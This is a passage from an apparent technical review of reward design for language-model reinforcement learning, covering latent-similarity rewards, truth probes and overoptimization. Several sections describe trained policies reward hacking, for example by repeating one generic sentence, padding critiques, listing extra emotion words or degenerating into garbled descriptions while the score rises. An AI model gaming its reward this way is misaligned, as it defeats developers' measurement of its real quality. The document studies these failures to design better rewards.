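| OmniSONAR | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.1% | 3.0% |

Across the 80 languages, SONAR almost never matches a sentence to an unrelated one, but about one time in ten it selects a near-copy with a different meaning.

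Janeiro and colleagues give examples with Portuguese source sentences. One source means that an infected person may infect 10 to 15 close contacts in a year, but SONAR's nearest English sentence had "will" instead of "may". SONAR also matched a report of an airliner hitting a wall to a negated version, even though the negation was ungrammatical ("did not saw"). MEXMA, another sentence encoder, matched white smoke to black smoke.

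MEXMA and OmniSONAR both chose the wrong translation of a sentence about 15 cm of rain. They selected a version with 15 inches, about two and a half times as much rain, over the correct one, which converts the amount to 6 inches. Janeiro and colleagues think OmniSONAR made this mistake because training on altered sentences taught it to match numbers exactly.

These errors mean that a reward based on similarity to a reference can score a response with one decisive word wrong above a correct response. The error rate could be higher or lower when both the response and the reference are in English, since this test also compares text across languages.

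The errors are weaker evidence about what probes can do. Across all 201 languages, SONAR still ranked the true translation first about 85% of the time, so its vectors usually register the altered word, and a trained probe might separate some of the pairs that cosine similarity confuses. But even if a vector recorded the word "will" perfectly, it wouldn't record that the word makes the sentence false.

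SONAR and OmniSONAR also learned mainly from translation. Reconstruction training pushes a pure autoencoder with enough capacity harder than translation does to keep "may" and "will" distinct, because it must reproduce the exact word. The distances between its embeddings could still be worse, as they were when Duquenne and colleagues added plain reconstruction to SONAR's training.

### Why predicting text can produce a truth signal

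A language model's hidden states, the activations passed from one layer to the next, can reflect how a response fits its prompt. They also come from a model trained to predict the next token, which sometimes depends on whether the text so far is true.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings* isolates the effect of prediction in a toy setting. Each training example contains two statements that each link a subject to an attribute, such as "France" to "Paris". The two statements are either both reliable or both corrupted by noise, which imitates how people who are wrong once tend to be wrong again.

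Suppose half the examples are reliable and the corrupted ones always contain a wrong attribute. A model that has learned the facts can check the first statement and use the result to predict the second. Its loss on the second attribute is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, lower than that of a model that can't tell which kind of example it is processing. Training on prediction therefore rewards the model for computing whether the first statement is true and retaining the result for later predictions. The paper reports that this setting reproduces the pattern in large models, where a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones.

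An autoencoder has less reason to do this, because its encoder can pass the wrong attribute straight to the decoder without detecting that it is wrong. Storing a one-bit "corrupted" label would also help the decoder, but it would save only the usual one nat per nat stored, so the loss doesn't favour it over other content.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes could predict a number's logarithm from the hidden states at its tokens, in both synthetic prompts and scientific papers, so those states represent quantity as well as digits. The contrast with the rainfall error isn't quite fair, though, because a sentence encoder has to fit the number into one vector along with the rest of the sentence.

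### Correctness probes and how far they transfer

*DePass* (2025) describes probes that classify text as truthful or untruthful from the hidden state at the final token. Their accuracy often exceeds 90% in the middle and later layers. One of the paper's two datasets is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in a model's hidden states that points from wrong answers to right ones. They gave the model a question with a candidate answer and took the hidden state at the last token, scaled to length 1. For each of fifty questions, they subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one. The direction is the average of these differences, and a new answer's score is the dot product of its state with that direction.

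Their control shows that such a method can easily find the wrong property. When they subtracted the state for an empty answer instead of a wrong one, the resulting direction was far more consistent across questions but much worse at choosing answers, because it had captured whether an answer was present. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored between 26% and 35% with three small models, where guessing gives about 25%. The direction based on wrong answers scored between 45% and 67%, compared with 35% to 44% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability per token.

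They then used the ARC direction on other tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing by probability.

| Task | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry questions | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history questions | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
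| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence's ending) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The direction transferred fairly well to other factual questions but made HellaSwag results worse. The directions for science, biology and TruthfulQA were close to perpendicular in most of the models, with cosines usually below 0.17. Some of that may be noise, because each direction was estimated from at most fifty examples, but the transfer results are also consistent with the direction differing between tasks.

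The large gains on TruthfulQA need cautious interpretation. Armstrong and colleagues describe the TruthfulQA direction as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones, and a classifier could detect much of that difference from hedging words. Their baseline, the model's own probabilities, can't rule this out.

The most important result for a reward involved free-form answers. A model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and choosing among them with the ARC direction gave 35.3% accuracy. This was slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer, while picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the change in format, since the direction came from short answers and the model wrote full sentences of varying length. A policy's responses vary in the same way, and training changes them further.

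The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that its authors have become more sceptical of their original claim, so the gains are best treated as provisional. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the finding of limited transfer. Probing hidden states at the exact answer tokens, it found that they encode truthfulness, but that probes generalize only between tasks requiring similar skills.

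### Rewarding responses that end alike

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, built a reward from hidden states without using labels. They sampled 1,000 solutions to a grade-school mathematics problem, took the final-layer state at each solution's last token, and had GPT-4o grade the solutions. The states for the 913 correct solutions were an average distance of 0.249 from the centre of the cluster, compared with 1.029 for the 34 incorrect ones.

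Their method, Latent-GRPO, turns this pattern into a reward. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and the algorithm scales their final states to length 1 and averages them. It then recomputes the average several times, giving less weight each time to states far from the current centre. If dᵢ is the distance of response i from the final centre μ, its reward is

rᵢ = (d_max − dᵢ) / (d_max − d_min).

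The closest response gets 1 and the farthest gets 0, even if all eight are correct. GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards as usual.

The table compares policies trained with this reward, with GPT-4o as a judge, and with a rule that checks the final answer. GSM8K contains grade-school problems and MATH contains competition problems.

| Test and reward | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
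|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4o judge | 53.5% | 64.2% | 72.1% |
| GSM8K, answer check | 58.4% | 71.6% | 79.9% |
| GSM8K, Latent-GRPO | 61.3% | 73.9% | 82.3% |
| MATH, GPT-4o judge | 52.9% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| MATH, answer check | 55.6% | 42.1% | 62.6% |
| MATH, Latent-GRPO | 58.5% | 78.5% | 77.5% |

Latent-GRPO matched or beat both the judge and the answer check, and training ran about twice as fast as with the judge. That speedup depends on a limit of two judge requests per second, which Zhang and colleagues imposed to simulate scarce resources. The answer check was as fast as Latent-GRPO, but that baseline may have had problems, since its 1.7B model scored well below its 0.6B model on MATH.

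On five other benchmarks, the trained 4B model averaged 81.9%, up from 78.5% before training. The 0.6B model's average fell from 39.5% to 37.2%, mainly because its score on a 500-problem MATH test dropped from 77.6% to 67.3%. The 0.6B model did even worse when it was trained with the judge.

The cluster doesn't establish that the final state encodes correctness. All the solutions in the plot answer the same problem, so the correct ones share a final answer, while wrong ones can differ from each other. With 913 correct solutions out of 1,000, the centre is bound to lie among them. The plot would look the same if the state encoded only the solution's final answer, or how the solution ended, and the paper has no control for either. The paper's plots for other models and subjects also use one problem each.

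If the reward measures agreement rather than correctness, it should fail when most responses share the same mistake. Suppose five of eight responses give the wrong answer, "12", and three give the correct answer, "15". If the wrong answers get rewards near 1 and the correct ones near 0, GRPO gives the wrong answers advantages of about 0.77 and the correct ones about −1.29. A useful control would reward each response for matching the group's most common final answer, without using hidden states, but the baselines don't include one.

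Agreement can still be a good training signal when the policy is usually right, and it doesn't require an encoder that recognizes correctness. An autoencoder's latents could support a similar reward if the final answer affected the distances between them enough, but differences in wording would probably affect those distances much more.

### A reward based on resemblance to good reasoning

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RLFR*, reward hidden states that resemble those from good reasoning. Their measure comes from flow matching, a way of training a network to turn noise into data. They mix a hidden state h with Gaussian noise ε to get

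hₜ = (1 − t)ε + t h,

and a network v tries to predict the difference h − ε from the mixture. The error is

d(h) = ‖v(hₜ, t) − (h − ε)‖².

After training on reference solutions, the network should make small errors on states like those it has seen and larger ones on unfamiliar states.

The error in predicting the difference h − ε is closely related to reconstruction error. Since h = hₜ + (1 − t)(h − ε), predicting the difference amounts to recovering the original state h from its noisy version hₜ. At t = 0.8, the value used in the experiments, an error in the predicted difference produces an error one fifth as long in the recovered state. RLFR therefore uses a kind of reconstruction reward, although it reconstructs activations that already reflect the prompt.

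The reward also includes correctness from a verifier, which checks each final answer and supplies the usual GRPO advantage. The flow adds a penalty of at most 0.01 for each token with a large error. Each token also receives the penalties of later tokens, so the total can be large in a long solution. During training, the network keeps learning from the policy's own solutions, but only those the verifier accepts.

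RLFR raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the verifier alone. Some of these gains come from very few problems. Two of the tests have 30 problems each, so Llama's improvement from 0% to 6.7% on each means two more correct answers per test.

In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, average accuracy on mathematics was 46.8% with the verifier alone and 49.2% with RLFR. It fell to 46.8% when the flow network stopped learning from accepted solutions during training, and was 47.9% when the researchers selected solutions by the model's uncertainty instead of by correctness. So the flow reward works best when its reference solutions have been checked for correctness by a verifier.

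The reward seems to depend partly on vocabulary. Early in training, frequently rewarded tokens included "frac", "sqrt" and "angle", while "problem", "need" and "determine" were often penalized. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a preference for tokens used to carry out the calculation. They also note that the same token, such as "frac", can be rewarded in one place and penalized in another, so the reward must also depend on context. A policy might still gain reward by writing more notation, but the verifier limits this.

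### What sparse autoencoders keep

Some reward models use features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as inputs. These features may encode correctness, because the activations that an SAE reconstructs may already encode it. The SAE can't add information about correctness that an activation lacks, but it can lose some if correctness accounts for little of the activation's variance.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on the activations. It uses 113 yes-or-no datasets, one of which consists of science questions with right or wrong answers. The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the SAE probe is a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differ most between the two classes.

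They tested whether having SAE probes available would help a practitioner. For each dataset, they selected the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the results on test data. They selected SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including the probes as an option slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

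SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes on eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in test sentences written in another language. It used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms but also one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward built on such features could inherit the same accidental associations.

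These results don't show that SAEs discard correctness. The averages cover many unrelated properties, and each probe used only a small selection of features, so it could miss a property spread over thousands of them. Probes with more features did better. The safer conclusion is that reconstructing an activation doesn't make its contents easier to use.

*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) looks for truth in SAE features using nearly matched pairs of prompts. Each prompt contains a question, a candidate answer, and a request to judge whether the claim is factually correct. The prompts in a pair are identical except that one has the true answer and the other a false one. The paper trains a sparse logistic regression to separate the two from the SAE features at the last token of the prompt.

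This controls for format much better than natural text does, but the answers still differ in wording. The model is also about to output "Yes" or "No" at that point, so the probe may pick up the coming verdict. A scoring head that reads a finished response the model hasn't been asked to judge might find a much weaker signal.

The SAEs themselves may also be flawed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the effect of massive activations, a few values so much larger than the rest that they can dominate a squared-error loss. It compares probes on standard SAEs with probes on a "bypass" variant, using labels for film and product reviews, news topics and emotions. None of those labels requires judging whether an answer is right, so the comparison between SAE features and ordinary activations still needs a matched-pair test for correctness.

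## How a reward built on similarity to a reference is gamed

The last two premises of the argument against latent rewards are about training. If surface features dominate a latent, a reward computed from it should rank responses mainly by their surface, and a policy trained on that reward should score higher while the quality of its responses stalls or falls. The same reasoning applies to any score that compares a response with a reference. Researchers have trained policies on many such scores, from counts of shared words to cosines between general sentence embeddings, with mixed results.

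### Three responses to one question

Suppose a prompt asks, "A train leaves at 14:10 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The reference response is "Ninety-five minutes is one hour and thirty-five minutes, so the train arrives at 15:45." The policy writes three responses:

- A wrong answer in the reference's words: "Ninety-five minutes is one hour and thirty-five minutes, so the train arrives at 15:35."
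- A right answer in other words: "It gets in at quarter to four."
- A generic answer as long as the reference: "The arrival time depends on when the train leaves and how long it takes."

| Response | Word overlap | Cosine | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, same wording | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Generic | 0.21 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| Right, other wording | 0.10 | 0.90 | −1.18 |

Word overlap here is twice the number of words the two texts share, divided by the total number of words in both. The right answer shares only "at" with the reference. The advantages come from the cosines, which are hypothetical. As in the arithmetic example, a wrong or missing answer adds 0.02 to the squared distance between latents and rephrasing adds 0.2, split equally here between wording and length. The right response would rank first only if a wrong or missing answer added more than 0.2, which is ten times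 the assumed amount.

The policy receives only the prompt, so it can't copy the reference, but it can learn what references usually look like. For latents of length 1, the cosine is a dot product, so a response's average score over the references it might be compared with is the dot product of its latent with the average reference latent. A policy that can't produce the right answer therefore scores best by resembling the average reference in length, format and vocabulary. The generic response is the more worrying of the two bad responses because some version of it fits almost any prompt.

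### A model in which the proxy works at first

A ranking error doesn't settle what happens over a whole training run, because a poor proxy can still move a policy in a useful direction. A small model shows how that can begin well and end badly. Let each response have a quality q and a surface feature s, such as length, which are independent standard normal variables on ordinary responses. The proxy and the true value are

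r = aq + bs and v = q − cs².

The true value falls when the surface is far from normal, as when an answer is much too short or much too long. Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(kr), where r is the proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this reweighted policy exactly maximizes the average proxy reward minus 1/k times the KL divergence from the starting policy. A weaker KL penalty therefore means a larger k.

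Reweighting moves the mean of q to ak and the mean of s to bk, and leaves both variances at 1. The average of s² is then 1 + b²k², so compared with the starting policy the true value has changed by

ak − cb²k².

The first term grows in proportion to k, but the penalty grows with the square of k. With a = 0.3, b = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the gain peaks at 0.28 when k is about 1.85 and turns negative beyond 3.7.

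| k | Gain in proxy | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 1.85 | 1.67 | 0.28 |
| 3.7 | 3.33 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 5.40 | −1.12 |

The proxy rises steadily throughout, but only a tenth of its rise comes from quality, because quality and surface contribute in the ratio a² to b².

A developer who checked this proxy on ordinary responses would find a correlation of 0.313 with true value. If c were zero, so that odd surfaces did no harm, the correlation would be 0.316 and true value would rise throughout training. The developer could hardly distinguish the two cases this way, because only about one ordinary response in 740 has s above 3, whereas the average response does at k = 3.7.

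The slope of the true value at any k equals the covariance between proxy and true value under the policy at that k. Here the slope is 0.3 − 0.162k, which starts at 0.3, reaches zero at the peak, and is −0.3 by k = 3.7. A correlation measured before training therefore gives only the initial slope, and a developer has to keep measuring on the responses the policy currently writes. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe the same process in general terms, saying that strong optimization leads the policy to produce kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy becomes unreliable.

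Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which true value changes direction at most once as optimization strengthens. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. To find the peak when value rises and then falls, they propose an algorithm that uses responses scored by both the proxy and the true reward. This still requires some measurement of true quality.

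### Overoptimization of learned reward models

The rise and fall is well documented for reward models trained on preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more quality judgments than people could supply, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

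With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

They chose the first formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The Gaussian model's KL divergence is 0.45k², so its gain in true value has the same form, d(0.447 − 0.18d).

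Gao and colleagues also distinguish two causes of a gap between proxy and true value. If the proxy is true value plus independent noise, then under mild assumptions true value keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly, which corresponds to c = 0. When true value falls instead, they think the main cause is that the proxy's relation to quality changes outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping.

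Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty behaved much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers suspect this depends on training settings. Their gold standard was itself a learned model, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between that model and what people want.

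*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these results. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't remove overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

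### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with learned reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They grouped responses from before and after training into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band, so any remaining gain could not come from writing longer responses.

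They then replaced the learned reward with one that used only length,

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. The win rates below are against the policy before reinforcement learning, with language models as judges.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
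| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 samples from the old policy | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length matched the learned rewards almost exactly. This may be partly because the judges like long answers, but that can't be the full explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples didn't help, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only policy and 100 for the old policy. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the length-only policy did better because the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

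Removing length from the reward was difficult. Balancing the WebGPT preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones cut the reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Much of what the model had learned from the preferences was to favor longer answers. On RLCD, the same balancing left a correlation of 0.62. SONAR's leading directions already order sentences largely by length, so using such a latent would make this shortcut even easier for a reward model to learn.

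### A similarity score has a ceiling

The learned rewards in these experiments could go on rising as responses got longer. A similarity score can't, because it reaches its maximum at the reference. The Gaussian model can represent this by replacing bs in the proxy with −½b(s − s₀)², where s₀ is the surface of the reference. If s₀ is 2 and the other values stay the same, the policy's surface settles near 2 however strong the optimization, and its cost in true value never exceeds c(s₀² − 1) = 0.3. At k = 3.7, where the linear proxy had lost its whole gain, this one has a gain of 0.95. (Quality still enters the proxy linearly here. In a real similarity score it would level off as well.)

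The premise that optimization exploits surface features therefore holds only in a weaker form for similarity rewards. These features can't grow without limit, but a policy that has matched the reference's length and style may get little further reward for matching its content. And if the reference is itself too long or badly written, the policy will move towards those faults.

The ceiling also protects against gaming only if unrelated texts score low. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation systems on each of several automatic metrics, including BLEURT, which correlates well with human ratings. Training an English-to-German system on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, while its BLEU score fell by 100%. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the system produced the same German text praising a hotel's location and staff. That text scores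 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues point out that hotel reviews were common in the translation data, which made such sentences easy for the system to produce.

Another metric, BARTScore, scores a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it. A German-to-English system trained on it learned to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. Systems trained on BLEU and BERTScore, which both match individual words or tokens, stayed stable. Yan and colleagues also found that adding a word-level loss made the fragile metrics safer to train on.

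BLEURT reads both texts together, so it can give one hypothesis a high score against any reference. A cosine between separately computed embeddings is more constrained. If a response has a cosine of 0.9 with each of two references, the references must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other. A single response can therefore score high against every reference only if the references are already close together, but references for a single kind of task often are.

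### Cosine similarity to a reference explanation

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, ran into this crowding when they used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions. The embeddings of different explanations all had high cosines with one another. They therefore subtracted a baseline. If v is the embedding of the policy's explanation, v* that of a tutor's explanation and v̄ the average embedding of explanations in the dataset, the reward is

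4 × [cos(v, v*) − cos(v, v̄)].

This baseline varies with the response and is largest for the most typical ones, so it discourages generic explanations. A perfectly average explanation has a cosine of 1 with v̄, so its reward can't be above zero. Subtracting a constant would have made no difference, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean.

It also means that the reference no longer has the highest possible score. If v* and v̄ have a cosine of 0.8, an exact copy of the reference scores 4 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.8. An embedding that pointed from the average towards the reference, exaggerating whatever is distinctive about it, would score about 2.5. There may be no text with that embedding. The policy doesn't seem to have found one, since the rewards in training were mostly between 0 and 1.

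ROUGE-L scores word overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. The policy also received one point for the correct final answer, one for the required format, and a reward for including some reasoning. Training ran for 1,000 steps, with six responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Three language models then compared explanations from different versions of the model, and these Elo ratings are based on their choices.

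| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| GRPO, cosine similarity | 1554.4 |
| GRPO, cosine similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 1507.1 |
| Further pretraining on textbooks, no GRPO | 1503.8 |
| GRPO, language model as judge | 1480.6 |
| Baseline model | 1466.8 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons. In a separate comparison, all three rewards led to the same final-answer accuracy, about 58%, up from 46.5% for the baseline.

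This is evidence that a general sentence embedding can be a useful reward, at least for 1,000 steps. The similarity term seems to have made the explanations read better without making the answers correct more often. Since a separate reward checked the answers, the experiment can't show what similarity would have done alone. No people rated the explanations, and language-model judges have their own biases toward surface features. Pappone and colleagues accept that a policy could still game the reward in ways they didn't foresee.

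*DP-RFT* (2026) tested a similarity reward by itself. It trains a model to write synthetic text that resembles a private collection, here medical abstracts from PubMed, so that other systems can learn from the synthetic text instead. The full reward includes a second term meant to prevent over-optimization of embedding similarity. Without that term, the synthetic text was closer to the private collection, but systems trained on it did notably worse. This happened with both models tested and fits the definition of reward hacking.

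Comparing a response with a reference may still be safer than scoring it alone. *Echo-N1* (2025) used a learned reward model, WorldPM, to train a model for empathetic conversation. When the reward was WorldPM's raw score, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was the predicted probability that the response was better than a fixed, highly rated one, hacking began after about 4,000. The delay may be due to the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1, but this reward nears 1 when the response is almost certain to be better than the reference, not when it matches the reference.

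*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* uses another safeguard, a cut-off that gives no reward to responses with a similarity below τ. The paper sets τ at the level the model reaches after initial fine-tuning. With GRPO, a group of poor responses would all score zero, so the small differences between them would not be amplified. The cut-off does not prevent a generic response from being rewarded if its similarity is above τ.

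### Rewards that don't charge for extra material

Some policies game a comparison by adding material. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique two responses and then choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice is unreliable because a model can guess correctly between two options. Even when strong models chose correctly, 20–30% of their critiques were flawed. The researchers therefore also rewarded agreement with a human-written critique.

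Another language model extracts the points made in each critique and matches them. Recall is the share of the person's points that the model's critique also makes, and precision is the share of the model's points that the person made. F1 combines the two. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, recall was the most accurate way to tell sound critiques from flawed ones, at 94%, compared with 86% for the corresponding F1 score.

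When recall was used as the reward in training, the model learned to write too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. If a person makes three points, a critique that makes twenty, including those three, has perfect recall but only 15% precision, which would limit its F1 to 0.26. Recall had been the best score for identifying sound critiques in a fixed sample, but it was easy to exploit once the policy could change what it wrote, as one would expect from the Gaussian model.

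The researchers switched to F1, computed on the main points only, and paid the bonus only when the verdict was right. In a one-epoch run, this did better than rewarding the verdict alone. But in longer runs the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its critiques became very long, and the reward for agreement rose while the verdicts got worse. Repetition may have raised precision because one good point counted several times. To fix this, the researchers told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

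*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a model that names the emotions of people in videos. The reward compares the model's emotion words with reference labels after grouping synonyms, so that "happy" and "joyful" count as one. It does not penalize extra synonyms, and each additional word is another chance to match a label, so the model learned to produce long lists. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) already reported the same behaviour.

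Lian and colleagues tried three penalties that multiply the reward when the list is longer than the reference. If the list has nine words and the reference has three, the strictest penalty leaves a seventh of the reward, the next a third and the mildest half. All three stopped the long lists. From strictest to mildest, the benchmark scores were 67.60, 67.79 and 68.05, compared with 68.39 without a penalty. The strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate during training. The unpenalized model's answers were the least readable, but the benchmark scores couldn't reflect this because the benchmark uses the same synonym rule as the reward.

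### When word overlap works as a reward

Surface matching can be a useful target. BLEU only counts matching sequences of one to four words, but *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that it agreed with users' preferences nearly as often as a reward model did. The paper used 889 prompts for which a user had chosen between two chatbot responses, with references written by strong language models. With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with the user 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response.

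They then trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU against a single reference as the entire reward. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, judged by a language model. "Imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning on the references.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
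| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU nearly matched the reward model on the Qwen models and slightly outperformed it on Llama. Two people who co-wrote the paper but hadn't seen the outputs before also compared the 7B model's responses to 120 prompts under the two rewards. One judged the BLEU-trained response at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%. On an automatic fact-checking measure, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the reward-model version on two of three question sets and level with it on the third.

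BLEU is a counterexample to the claim that a surface-based reward must lead to reward hacking. It can work because long factual answers that share the reference's wording often share its content too. In one example, the response with the higher BLEU score gave the world population in 2000 as 6.1 billion, matching the reference, and the other gave a wrong figure. BLEU also discourages both padding, which lowers the share of matching word sequences, and responses shorter than the reference, which it penalizes directly. Chang and colleagues found that agreement with users depended on both the sequence matching and the penalty for short responses.

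Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, got much worse results from the same kind of reward. They trained instruction-tuned models with GRPO, using ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward. GPT-4's average rating of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they also collected human ratings and compared two learned rewards. GRM scores a response without a reference, while their own PrefBERT predicts a human rating from the response and the reference together.

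| 3B model | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRM | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

The overlap rewards, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, did little for quality here, but they didn't inflate length. Policies trained on them tended to give generic responses. For example, when asked to sort a set of AI technologies into categories, they defined each technology instead. Their rewards barely rose during training, so this looks more like the result of a weak signal than a successful exploit. GRM did inflate length, and GPT-4 approved of the results while people did not.

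The quality of the references probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. On one of Li and colleagues' three datasets, where the references are casual answers from Reddit, the 1.5B model's rating fell from 3.61 to 2.34 with BERTScore and to 2.18 with plain imitation of the references. On a dataset with references written by a language model, BERTScore lowered the rating only from 3.44 to 3.05. A similarity reward pulls a policy towards its references, which helps only if they are better than what the policy already writes. Chang and colleagues began with models that had little or no instruction training and had much to gain. They also found that references from a very small language model agreed with users 60.9% of the time, less often than the rule of choosing the longer response did.

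They also trained for only one pass, on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores, so training may have stopped before any peak. Most of the prompts came from writing tasks, where BLEU had agreed well with the reward models. Agreement was poor in mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can take many forms, as with the train that arrives at "quarter to four", and a single wrong digit changes very few word sequences.

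## Experiments that optimized a policy against a latent or a reconstruction reward

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model using the similarity between an ordinary text autoencoder's latents as the reward. The nearest evidence comes from systems that used a reconstruction-trained component in training in some other way. In some, reconstruction quality is the reward. In others, the policy chooses among latents as its actions, and the reward comes mostly from another source. A latent can also constrain the policy to stay close to familiar behaviour.

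### Natural language autoencoders and their reward

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the clearest case of a reconstruction reward. The verbalizer (the policy) gets a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild an activation more accurately from its description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a reward of 2s − 2, where s is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original activation. The reward ranges from −4 for a vector pointing the opposite way to 0 for a perfect reconstruction, and it ranks descriptions in the same order as s. But the reconstructor also keeps learning during training, so it can adapt to whatever code the verbalizer adopts.

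That code doesn't have to be English. In some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. This was reward hacking, because an NLA is meant to produce descriptions that people can read.

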